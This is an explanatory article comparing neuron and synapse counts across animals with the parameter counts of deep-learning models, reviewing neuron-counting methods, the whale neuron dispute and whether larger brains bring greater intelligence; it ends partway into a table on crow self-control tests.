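# Brains and deep learning compared: neuron counts across species and whether intelligence requires a threshold of compute

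## What is being compared, and what does the threshold claim say?

A brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons. An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, run on a computer, whose design early researchers loosely modelled on neurons. Deep learning is the training of artificial networks with many layers, and it produced the language models that now write and answer questions. Brains and artificial networks both consist of many simple parts joined by adjustable connections, so people compare their sizes to draw conclusions about how capable a machine of a given size could be and whether intelligence requires a minimum size.

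### Neurons, units and connections

A neuron receives signals through fine, branching fibres called dendrites and sends signals along a long fibre called the axon. One cell's axon meets another cell's dendrite at a synapse. At most synapses, an arriving impulse releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The cell sums these changes, and when its voltage rises far enough it fires, sending a brief electrical impulse called an action potential down its axon to the next synapses. Learning changes the synapses. *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution* (2026) notes that these connections can strengthen or weaken, and that Donald Hebb proposed a rule for this in 1949.

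An artificial unit keeps the summing and drops nearly everything else. It takes a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. They start at random values, and training adjusts them slightly, example by example, to reduce the network's error.

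A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, where every input connects to every output, has 1,000 × 1,000 = one million weights, plus 1,000 constants that hardly affect the total. Each output needs 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, so one pass through the layer takes about two million operations. Each operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOP/s is the number done per second. At 100 passes a second, the layer needs about 200 million FLOP/s.

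Training takes more computation per example than running the layer does, because after the forward pass the computer works backwards through the layer to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to about six million FLOP per example, or 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a billion examples. That total is the layer's training compute, and it is needed only once. Inference compute is the two million FLOP needed each time the finished layer runs.

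The same small layer shows why a parameter is closer to a synapse than to a neuron. It has 1,000 output units and a million weights, which sit on the connections between units. A weight sets how strongly one unit influences another and changes with learning, roughly as a synapse does. Doubling the units on both sides quadruples the number of weights, so the two quantities rise together but not in proportion. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, a popular statement of the case for size, treats "more neurons" and "more parameters" as related quantities. That is fine for a loose trend, but comparing a neuron count directly with a parameter count is misleading. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which is about twice the number of neurons in a human brain but some 600 to 6,000 times smaller than the brain's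 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

Even weights and synapses are only loosely comparable, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) contrasts the complex biochemistry of a synapse with the simple additions and multiplications of an artificial network, which suggests that one synapse may be equivalent to several weights. But many artificial networks apply the same weight at every position in an image or a text, whereas a brain needs a separate synapse for each position, so one weight can also correspond to several synapses.

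### Orders of magnitude

The best small-brain numbers come from wiring diagrams. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the whole brain of one female fruit fly from electron microscope images. That brain has 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them, and about 130 million synapses in total. The same paper gives 300 neurons and 10⁴ synapses for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Researchers count neurons in mammals by dissolving the tissue and sampling the cell nuclei in the resulting suspension. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) uses that method and reports 86 billion neurons in the human brain. The ranges for human synapses and for the largest artificial networks come from an admittedly crude comparison in *Hostages* (2026). Many developers of leading models do not publish parameter counts, so the 2026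 row covers a class of networks rather than one named model.

| System | Neurons | Synapses or parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, nervous system | about 300 | 10⁴ synapses |
| Fruit fly, whole brain | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 10⁸ synapses |
| House mouse, whole brain | 7 × 10⁷ | 10¹¹ to 10¹² synapses (rough) |
| Human, whole brain | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses |
| GPT-3 (2020) | – | 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters |
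| Largest networks of 2026 | – | 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters |

The mouse's synapse figure is estimated by multiplying its neuron count by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. The well-known human neuron count is also uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that it rests on too few brains to support a range narrower than 61 to 99 billion. Neither uncertainty changes a row by more than about one order of magnitude.

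The mouse brain has about 71 million neurons by the usual estimate, though writers often say hundreds of millions. Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues (2018), in *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain*, put the recent consensus at around 70 million neurons out of some 111 million cells. Counting every cell as a neuron would therefore overstate the number, and some writers may also be confusing the mouse with the rat, which has about 200 million neurons. Other mouse counts are lower. Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015), in *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, found an average of 47.5 million in 19 males, excluding the olfactory bulb, and *The Absolute Number of Oligodendrocytes in the Adult Mouse Brain* gives 50.5 million for a different strain.

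By number of connections, the largest networks of 2026 are close to a mouse brain and between 100 and 10,000 times smaller than a human brain. They answer questions in fluent prose, which no mouse can do, but they were not built to find food or escape cats as a mouse does. The dispute is over whether the table's ranking by size is also a ranking by ability.

### Three claims that usually travel together

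The size claim is that intelligence depends mainly on the number of neurons or, in a machine, of parameters. Herculano-Houzel argued in 2009 that the mental abilities of species follow the absolute number of neurons, rather than brain mass or the encephalization quotient, which is actual brain mass divided by the mass expected for an animal of that body size. Astral Codex Ten applies the idea to individual people and to AI models, but for animals it counts the neurons of the cerebral cortex and not those of the cerebellum. Excluding the cerebellum changes the numbers a great deal, since by Herculano-Houzel's figures the human cortex holds 16 billion neurons and the cerebellum 69 billion.

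Astral Codex Ten's best guess about why the number of neurons matters is crowding. A network has more concepts to store than units to store them in, so each unit takes part in several concepts. A smaller network has to pack more concepts into each unit, which blurs them more. This is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. The size claim is safer as a claim about differences between species than about differences between individual people. In 2009, Herculano-Houzel warned against extending it to individuals, and when she and her colleagues compared the 19 mice, the animals with larger brains did not reliably have more neurons.

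The threshold claim, that intelligence is absent or negligible below some large size, is stronger than the size claim and does not follow from it, because ability could rise smoothly from the worm upwards. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a paper about building hardware for very large networks, describes a version called the "biology counting argument". Human brains have roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and biological neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial units, so human-level intelligence may need 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. The paper presents this as a reasonable hypothesis and does not claim to know the answer.

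The human brain shows that about 10¹⁴ synapses, arranged as evolution arranged them, are enough for human intelligence. The claim that this many are necessary also assumes that an artificial parameter can never do the work of many synapses, and that the brain has little to spare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) disputes the second assumption. It argues that much of the brain runs the body and handles detailed sensation and movement, that the cerebellum contributes little to having a mind, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. Leaving out what a mind could do without might cut the requirement by a factor of ten or more. That estimate is itself a plausibility argument, since nobody has identified the smaller set of neurons that would be enough. Leaving out the cerebellum would also cut the synapse count far less than the neuron count, because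 most cerebellar neurons are tiny cells with only a handful of input synapses each.

One objection to the whole comparison is the claim that brains are prewired. If brains are mostly wired before any learning from the outside world begins, an artificial network that starts from random weights is a poor model of one. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI* treats "evolutionary pre-training" as the brain's counterpart to the large datasets of artificial networks, and gives the example of innate threat detection, which is present because of genes and development. In AI, pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The objection is attractive because of the difference in experience. *Hostages* estimates that the largest models train on roughly 10¹³ words or word-pieces, while a person meets perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood,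 which is 10,000 to 100,000 times fewer.

"Mostly prewired" is vague, however. Genes might fix particular connections, or only the broad layout and the rules of learning, and a genome is far too small to list a human brain's synapses one by one. The objection also applies only to training compute, because it concerns how the connections got their strengths. Inference compute is the same whether genes or experience set those strengths, because the finished brain has the same number of synapses to run.

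### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who argue about thresholds often mean different things. One is a minimum size for a given task. Such minimums certainly exist, as a tiny network shows. Suppose a unit receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. It switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds some cutoff c. It must stay off when both inputs are 0, so c is at least 0. It must switch on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than c. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2c, which is at least c, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are 1. No amount of training can fix this, but a network with two extra units between the inputs and the output can solve the problem.

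For tasks of this sort, a success is more informative than a failure. Dorkenwald and colleagues point out that the fly's brain lets it see, smell, hear, walk, fly, navigate and form long-term memories. The fly's versions of these abilities therefore need no more than about 140,000 neurons. When a small animal or network fails, the cause may be its size, but it may also be its training, its senses or a badly chosen test.

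A threshold can also mean a sudden jump in ability at some size. Herculano-Houzel writes that ability might grow exponentially with the number of neurons in a brain, and "might even be subject to a thresholding effect" at critical points. These proposals differ because an exponential curve has no special point where ability jumps. Telling a jump from a steep curve requires testing systems of similar design at many sizes between small and large, with a score that gives partial credit. If the middle sizes are missing, or the test records only pass or fail, a smooth improvement can look like a jump.

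The third meaning, used in the counting argument, is a single minimum for intelligence in general. It is the hardest to support because it requires evidence that systems of many designs fail an agreed criterion of intelligence below roughly the same size and meet it above that size. One clear case of general intelligence in a smaller system would refute it. A jump on one test would not establish it, and neither would a minimum for one task, since different tasks may have very different minimums.

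### How anyone measures intelligence here

For animals, researchers use problem-solving tests (finding hidden food, reaching around a barrier, using a tool) and observations of behaviour in the wild, such as flexible foraging or complicated social life. Some of the evidence is much thinner. Herculano-Houzel, for example, says it is "anecdotally evident" to any observer that macaques are more flexible than cows and horses. She is very likely right, but human observers may be biased towards other primates, and an anecdote cannot show how much more flexible the monkeys are.

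Researchers usually test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Benchmarks give exact numbers, and a developer can run the same one on models of many sizes. The scores still depend on how the tester words the questions and on whether the answers were in the training data. A high score can also reflect a narrow ability. In May 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, but it could do nothing else of note. According to *Hostages*, chess then lost much of its standing as a sign of intellect.

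No single scale measures intelligence in both animals and language models. A language model cannot attempt the string-pulling tasks given to crows, and crows cannot take written exams. Each test also assumes particular senses, motives and experience. Even among animals, the results mostly give a ranking with no zero point or unit, so "three times the neurons, three times the intelligence" has no definite meaning. By Herculano-Houzel's estimate, the number of neurons roughly triples from baboons to gorillas and again from gorillas to humans, but she does not claim that ability triples too, and she notes that such differences are hard to quantify. Researchers can still ask whether, and how smoothly, scores rise with size among primates or within one family of models, because the test and the general design stay roughly the same. That is not possible when comparing a mouse with a language model.

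## How many neurons do different animals have, and how reliable are the counts?

A mammal's brain has too many neurons to count one by one, so researchers count a small sample and multiply. Nearly every published figure for a mammal or bird comes from one of two methods. One is the isotropic fractionator, mentioned earlier, in which researchers dissolve the tissue. The other is stereology, in which they slice the tissue and count cells in a sample of the slices. The two methods agree well in the best direct test, on part of a chimpanzee's brain. For whales, they differ by a factor of four or more, so whether a whale's cortex has more neurons than a human's or about as many as a baboon's depends on the method used.

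### Dissolving the tissue

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced the isotropic fractionator, a method for counting brain cells, in 2005. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The researcher cuts the brain into its main parts, weighs them, and grinds each piece in a glass tube with detergent that breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. A fluorescent dye that binds to DNA makes all the nuclei visible. The researcher shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread (hence "isotropic"), takes four tiny samples, and counts 60 to 300 nuclei in each under a microscope. The average number per millilitre, multiplied by the volume of the liquid, gives the number of cells in the piece.

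To identify the neurons, the researcher soaks another sample overnight in an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells. The researcher then checks at least 500 nuclei for NeuN and multiplies the share that has it by the number of cells to get the number of neurons.

Suppose a piece of cortex makes 40 millilitres of liquid, and samples of 100 nanolitres contain 150 nuclei on average. That is 1.5 million nuclei per millilitre, or 60 million cells in the piece. If 100 of 500 nuclei checked carry NeuN, a fifth of the cells, or 12 million, are neurons.

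The method has two advantages for large brains. Neurons can be crowded in one region and sparse in another without affecting the count, because the researcher samples only after mixing. Swelling or shrinkage during preservation also does not affect the count, because the calculation does not use the tissue's original volume.

The method assumes that every cell has exactly one nucleus, as *Use of flow cytometry for high-throughput cell population estimates in brain tissue* states, and that grinding destroys few nuclei. The least secure assumption concerns NeuN, the protein used to identify neurons. According to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*, a count of eight carnivore species, a few kinds of neuron lack it but are too rare to affect the totals. The best known are Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellum. The human cerebellum has 28 million Purkinje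 cells and 109 billion granule cells, according to stereological figures that Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014) collected in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Missing every Purkinje cell would therefore change the total by about 0.03 per cent.

A bigger risk is that the antibody works poorly in the tissue of some species. *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, which extended the method to birds and reptiles, used one NeuN antibody for birds and a different one for reptiles. If an antibody fails to mark some neurons, the total cell count stays correct, but those neurons are counted as non-neuronal cells. This error would be hard to notice in tissue where neurons are a small minority.

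### Counting in slices

Stereology estimates the number of neurons from samples of intact tissue. The researcher cuts the tissue into thin sections, picks sections at regular intervals, and counts the neurons inside small, evenly spaced frames on each one. If the sample covers one section in ten, a thousandth of each section's area and half of its thickness, then each neuron counted represents 10 × 1,000 × 2 = 20,000 neurons in the brain.

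Old neuron counts from brain sections were often too high because a knife can split one nucleus between two slices, and an observer may count it twice. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* describes an early remedy, the Abercrombie correction, which adjusts the raw count for the size of the nuclei and the thickness of the slice. Modern stereologists usually avoid the problem by counting a cell only if a chosen point on it, such as the top of the nucleus, comes into focus inside the counting frame.

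Walløe and colleagues maintain that a stereological count is unbiased if the observer can identify every cell and samples correctly at every stage. *Total Number Is Important*, a defence of stereology, points out that grinding up a brain destroys all information about how its cells were arranged, which stereology preserves. The fractionator also requires someone to cut out the region of interest accurately beforehand, so it can't be used on very small regions or single layers.

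The best direct test of whether the counting methods agree used one chimpanzee. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons in its primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. They dissolved this area from the right hemisphere and used the fractionator, which gave 652 million neurons when a person counted the nuclei and 665 million when a machine did. They sliced the same area from the left hemisphere and used stereology, which gave 695 million. The gap of about 6 per cent might be a real difference between the hemispheres.

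This is good evidence that both methods can work, but it comes from a region with clear borders and fairly uniform tissue, where stereology works best. Neuron density varies a great deal across a whole cortex, so a researcher needs to sample many more frames. Walløe and colleagues list 2.8 billion neurons for the neocortex (the layered part that makes up most of the mammalian cortex) of a rhesus monkey, while the fractionator gives 1.7 billion for the monkey's whole cortex. Herculano-Houzel's group includes the hippocampus and amygdala in its cortical figures and the stereologists leave them out, so the gap would be slightly larger if both counts covered the same tissue.

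### Does the human brain have 86 billion neurons?

In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues applied the fractionator to the brains of four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of causes unrelated to the brain. They found an average of 86.1 billion neurons, which is the source of the famous figure. The cortical and cerebellar figures given earlier come from the same four brains.

The study reported the average, the standard deviation (8.1 billion) and the lowest and highest values, but not the four separate totals. Goriely worked these out from the published numbers as 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of the wider population. The standard error is 8.1 billion divided by the square root of 4, or about 4.1 billion. Multiplying this by 3.18, the value for a sample of only four brains, gives a margin of about 13 billion either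 way, so the interval runs from about 73 to 99 billion.

Goriely found only one other fractionator study of whole human brains. In it, Lent's group counted an average of 67.3 billion neurons in the brains of five women aged 71 to 84, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. This interval barely touches the men's. Goriely's overall range of 61 to 99 billion runs from the bottom of the women's interval to the top of the men's, so it is not a confidence interval for any one population.

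None of the explanations for the gap is convincing. The men's brains were heavier, at 1,509 grams on average against 1,291, and scaling up the women's average neuron count in proportion would raise it to 78.6 billion. But among the five women, neuron number did not follow brain weight. The second-lightest brain had the most neurons and the second-heaviest had the fewest. Age may play a part, though Goriely cites work that finds little loss of cortical neurons in normal ageing. Small differences in how the two laboratories handled the tissue may also contribute.

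In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) defended the number, even though his own group had produced the lower count. He stressed how hard it is to study human brains after death and how much depends on good cell markers, and he recommended caution in using such estimates. The difficulty explains why the samples are small, but it does not make the interval narrower. The nine brains average about 76 billion, and that average mixes middle-aged men with elderly women. "Around 86 billion" is a fair description of the four men, but as an estimate for people in general it could easily be wrong by ten billion or more.

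Neuron counts may depend more on the counting method than on which brains are counted. Walløe and colleagues used stereology on the brains of 94 Danes and found an average of 19 billion neocortical neurons in women and 23 billion in men, with individuals ranging from 14.7 to 32 billion. A separate stereological study of 19 men found 109 billion granule cells. Adding the male figures gives over 130 billion neurons, about 50% more than Azevedo and colleagues found. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages were 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. So the human cortical count, which people often quote as 16 billion, is uncertain by a factor of about two. This is too little to affect a comparison with a mouse, but it could affect a comparison with a gorilla.

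### Why a bigger brain may not have many more neurons

Brain weight is a poor guide to neuron number across different groups of animals. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a study of hoofed mammals, compares a pig with a bonnet monkey. The pig's brain weighs 68 grams and has 2.2 billion neurons, while the monkey's weighs 62 grams and has 3.8 billion. The two brains have similar numbers of non-neuronal cells, 4.6 billion in the pig and 4.9 billion in the monkey.

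Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators describe such differences with scaling rules, which are formulas fitted to many species at once. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give these two, where M is brain mass in grams and N is the number of neurons in the whole brain:

Non-primate mammals: M = e^(−23.795) × N^1.291

Primates: M = e^(−21.061) × N^1.130

With an exponent of 1, brain mass would rise in proportion to the number of neurons, and an exponent above 1 means that mass rises faster. A non-primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about 20 times heavier (10^1.291), and a primate brain with ten times as many is about 13 times heavier (10^1.130).

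The gap in brain mass between non-primates and primates widens as the number of neurons rises. At one billion neurons, the formulas give 19 grams for a non-primate and 11 grams for a primate. At 86 billion, they give about 6.1 kilograms for a non-primate and 1.6 kilograms for a primate. The four men's brains averaged 1.5 kilograms. Brain mass rises faster with neuron count in rodents than in non-primates in general, and a rodent brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh more than 45 kilograms.

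The cause seems to be neuron size. Other brain cells, most of them glia (which support the neurons), are about equally dense in all the mammals that the group has studied. In non-primates, neurons are sparser in larger brains, so each neuron, with its dendrites and axon, must take up more room. Primate neurons increase much less in size. The contrast is strongest in the cortex, where mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power 1.576 in non-primates and 1.087 in primates. A cortex with ten times the neurons is therefore about 38 times heavier in non-primates and 12 times heavier in primates.

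These rules describe averages, and individual species can deviate widely from them. The formulas underestimate brain weight by a little under a quarter for the pig and the bonnet monkey. The raccoon has twice the neurons that the rule predicts, and the brown bear has only about a quarter of the cortical neurons expected for a cortex of its mass. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate with its number of neurons, which bears on the later question of whether humans crossed a threshold. But a related primate formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use to predict cortical neurons from brain mass gives 24.5 billion for humans, 50% more than the fractionator count of 16.3 billion. The rules also don't hold among individuals of one species, as the five women's brains and the 19 mice in the previous section show.

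### Small brains with many neurons

Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) used the fractionator on 28 species of birds and found that parrots and songbirds pack their neurons more densely than any primate. Their brains average about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 3.1 billion neurons in a 21-gram brain. By the formulas above, a primate would need a 38-gram brain to have that many neurons, and a typical non-primate mammal would need an 84-gram brain.

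Parrots and members of the crow family also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. The macaw's pallium has about 1.9 billion neurons, compared with 1.7 billion in the cortex of a rhesus monkey, whose brain weighs over four times as much. The short distances between the birds' small neurons may help signals travel quickly, but neuron counts alone cannot show whether a macaw uses its neurons better than a monkey does.

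### The whale dispute

Whales and dolphins have the largest brains of any animals. In 2007, Eriksen and Pakkenberg estimated by stereology that the neocortex of the northern minke whale has 12.8 billion neurons. Other stereologists later reported 15 billion for the harbour porpoise and over 37 billion for the pilot whale, compared with about 20 billion for humans by the same method. If the pilot whale figure is right, humans do not have the most cortical neurons of any animal. The figure would also be evidence against Herculano-Houzel's claim that the number of cortical neurons is the best predictor of ability across species.

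Her group had already doubted these figures. Whales descend from relatives of hippos, so in 2014 the group used the hoofed-mammal rule to predict only about 3 billion cortical neurons for the pilot whale. To test the rule, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues obtained the brain of one adult male minke whale, removed within an hour of death, from commercial whalers in Iceland. They processed the whole right half, dividing its cortex into 148 blocks, and doubled the results.

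The complete brain weighed 2.7 kilograms and had 57.5 billion neurons by this count. The cortex made up three quarters of the weight but had only 3.2 billion neurons. The cerebellum had 54.2 billion, or 94 per cent of the total, and the rest of the brain had about 88 million. For a cortex of that mass, the rule for non-primates predicts 3.4 billion neurons and the primate rule predicts 35.9 billion.

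Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the earlier figure on sparse sampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, so each neuron counted represented some 60 million. They used about 20 frames on each section, and the average frame contained less than one neuron. The 2025 team checked at least 500 nuclei in each block, or some 74,000 across the cortex.

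Small samples do not fully explain the difference, however. Counting 215 randomly placed neurons gives a chance error of roughly 7 per cent. Uneven tissue makes the error larger, but it should make some counts too high and others too low, and the whale figures are all far above the fractionator's. The 2007 total implies an average of about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter (the part of the cortex that contains most of the cell bodies). In the 2025 count, the densest block had only 4,510 and the average was 2,367. If the 2025 densities are right, a poor choice of sampling sites could have produced the 2007 total only if the frames fell mostly in the densest layers. A systematic error seems more likely, perhaps in recognising neurons or in calculating the volume of the cortex.

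The fractionator could also be wrong. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that the two methods agree about the other cells in the whale's cortex. Eriksen and Pakkenberg found 98 billion glia. The new study found 133 billion non-neuronal cells, or about 89 billion without the third that the researchers attribute to blood vessels. This agreement supports the total cell count, but it is weak evidence that the NeuN marker detected all the neurons. If the antibody had missed ten billion neurons, they would have been counted as non-neuronal cells, raising that count by only 8 per cent.

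Two results make such a large failure less likely. The same antibody marked 54 billion neurons in the cerebellum, about as many as the rule predicts for a cerebellum of that mass. The cortical count also fits the rule for hoofed mammals, but this is weaker evidence because the same research group derived that rule with the same method. Older direct counts in the fin whale gave 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram, which is two to three times the new minke figure but well below the 2007 figure.

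The sample is also only one animal. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that individuals of a species differ by perhaps 20 to 50 per cent, far less than the fourfold gap. They are probably right, since one ordinary minke whale is unlikely to have four times as many neurons as another. They are less careful when they extend the rule to other species. Their table predicts 2.2 billion cortical neurons for the harbour porpoise from a brain mass of 1,735 grams, but Walløe and colleagues list the porpoise's brain at 413 grams. For that mass the same formula gives only 0.9 billion, about a sixteenth of the stereological estimate of 15 billion. Walløe and colleagues' figures would also give the porpoise more than twice as many neocortical neurons per gram of brain as a human, which is hard to believe because porpoises are related to cattle.

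Both sides have a stake in the answer. Herculano-Houzel has a method and a theory to defend, while Bente Pakkenberg, who co-wrote the 2007 minke count, leads the opposing tradition of measurement. Herculano-Houzel is also editor-in-chief of the journal that published the new count, though the journal excluded her from the review and another editor handled the paper. The lower figure is better supported for the minke whale, because the sample is far larger and the cerebellum provides a check on the marker. For the pilot whale, the lower figure is still a prediction, and neither 3 billion nor 37 billion is settled. The two laboratories could settle the question directly by counting the two halves of one whale brain, as Miller and colleagues did with the chimpanzee's visual cortex.

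### Counts for twelve species

In most mammals, most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. Mammals usually have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, but the minke whale has 17 and the African elephant about 45. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that an elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, with 97.5 per cent of them in the cerebellum. They suggest that the extra cells may serve sensation and movement, and Herculano-Houzel's group has elsewhere linked them to the elephant's muscular trunk. The elephant ranks far above humans by whole-brain neurons but below the gorilla by cortical neurons.

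Some figures in the table below are more reliable than others. Researchers counted only the gorilla's cerebellum and calculated its other figures from the primate rules. The gorilla's total is based on *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, which states that humans have about three times as many brain neurons as gorillas. The birds' cerebellar figures are upper limits, calculated by subtracting the pallium from the whole brain. The honeybee figure is approximate and comes from older counts in stained sections. Bees have no pallium or cerebellum, and about a third of their neurons are in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures important for learning and memory. "Fractionator" means the isotropic fractionator throughout.

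| Species | Whole brain | Cortex or pallium | Cerebellum | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | 251 billion | Fractionator, one animal |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion | 69 billion | Fractionator, four men |
| Minke whale | 57.5 billion | 3.2 billion (stereology: 12.8 billion) | 54.2 billion | Fractionator, one hemisphere doubled |
| Pilot whale | – | over 37 billion (scaling rule: about 3 billion) | – | Stereology |
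| Gorilla | about 30 billion | 8–9 billion | about 20 billion | Fractionator for cerebellum, scaling rules for the rest |
| Rhesus monkey | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 4.6 billion | Fractionator |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | at most 1.2 billion | Fractionator |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | at most 1 billion | Fractionator |
| Domestic pig | 2.2 billion | 430 million (neocortex only) | – | Fractionator for whole brain, stereology for neocortex |
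| Rat | 200 million | 31 million | 139 million | Fractionator |
| House mouse | 71 million | 14 million | 42 million | Fractionator |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million | none | none | Counts in stained sections |

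## Do animals with more neurons behave more intelligently?

Among closely related animals, species with bigger brains and more neurons usually do better on tests of learning and self-control. The pattern is weaker between distantly related groups. Ravens have matched chimpanzees on a self-control test, though their brains are about 25 times smaller. The difference in neuron count is smaller than the difference in brain size, but chimpanzees still have more neurons. Very few species have both a neuron count and a comparable test score, so the evidence is thin either way.

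### Four measures and what each gets wrong

Absolute brain size is the simplest measure, and it ranks elephants and whales above humans. It also doesn't account for body size. A large animal has more skin to feel with and more muscle to control, and some of its extra brain tissue presumably does that work. The review *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* therefore predicts that if two species have brains of equal size, the one with the smaller body will have the cognitive advantage.

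The encephalization quotient, an animal's actual brain mass divided by its expected brain mass, is meant to correct for body size. In the classic version for mammals, the expected mass in grams is 0.12 × (body mass in grams)^(2/3). According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, humans score about seven, and the quotient wrongly ranks capuchins, which are small South American monkeys, above gorillas. A 3-kilogram capuchin has an expected brain mass of 25 grams and an actual one of about 67, so it scores 2.7. A 120-kilogram gorilla has an expected brain mass of 292 grams and an actual one of about 490, so it scores only 1.7.

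The trouble comes from the exponent, which *A farewell to EQ* estimates differently, using primate species in which males are much bigger than females. A line fitted through the average male and the average female of each species gave an exponent of about 0.27 instead of two thirds. Dividing brain mass by body mass to the power 0.27 gives the capuchin 7.7 and the gorilla 21, which restores the expected order. In the paper's analysis, this correction also fit studies of primate ability better than the quotient did. It does not work for every mammal, though, since it gives about 71 to an elephant with a 4.6-kilogram brain and a 5-tonne body, and about 74 to a 70-kilogram human with a 1.5-kilogram brain.

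Counting neurons in the whole brain avoids the distortion caused by differences in neuron size, but it puts the elephant far above humans because the elephant's cerebellum is so large. Counting only cortical or pallial neurons gives the order human, gorilla, elephant, minke whale, macaw, rhesus monkey, raven, pig, rat and mouse. This looks like the most sensible of the four rankings, mostly because it agrees with what people already believed. It also puts ravens below rhesus monkeys, although ravens have beaten the monkeys on at least one test.

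### Absolute size among primates

In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues compared how well several measures of brain size predict cognitive ability in non-human primates. The ability scores came from an earlier meta-analysis that combined published laboratory tests into one estimate for each genus. The tests included telling objects apart, remembering a location after a delay, and reversal learning, in which the rewarded choice switches without warning. Overall brain size predicted the scores better than the encephalization quotient, which corrects for body size. The press report *Bigger is smarter* (2007) suggested that this correction may be a mistake.

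Deaner told Grand Valley State University's news service that "completely controlling for body size is almost certainly a mistake". He added that some correction is probably necessary, but that the team had too few species to settle the matter. Without a correction, he said, it would be puzzling that men generally have larger brains than women but there are no consistent sex differences in IQ. Later primate research has mostly supported the main finding. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* cites seven references for the finding that absolute brain size or the neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain, predicts ability better than relative brain size.

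Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) extended the comparison beyond primates, testing 567 animals of 36 species on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at either end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and hits the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly finds food under container A, then watches the experimenter move it to container B, and fails if it looks under A. Absolute brain volume best predicted success, and brain volume relative to body mass had no significant effect across all 36 species.

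This result depends heavily on monkeys and apes. The sample had 23 primate species, six other mammals, and seven birds. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reports that the link with brain size was significant among monkeys and apes (p < 0.01) but not among the other mammals (p = 0.71). With so few other mammals, the study could easily have missed a real but modest effect. Elephants, which have the largest brains in the sample, did poorly, but they completed only one of the tasks, according to Live Science's *Animals with Bigger Brains Have More Self-Control*.

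MacLean's team called the ability self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* disputes the label, because researchers usually reserve the term for giving up a small reward now to get a bigger one later. Neither task offers that choice, and an animal can pass both by suppressing a single movement.

### Crows against apes

Few of MacLean's birds were crows, which have large brains for their size and a reputation for cleverness. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, with ten trials for each bird. They left out A-not-B, partly because MacLean's team had given each animal only one trial of it. They then compared their results with MacLean's scores for other species:

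| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Cylinder trials passed |
|---|---|---|
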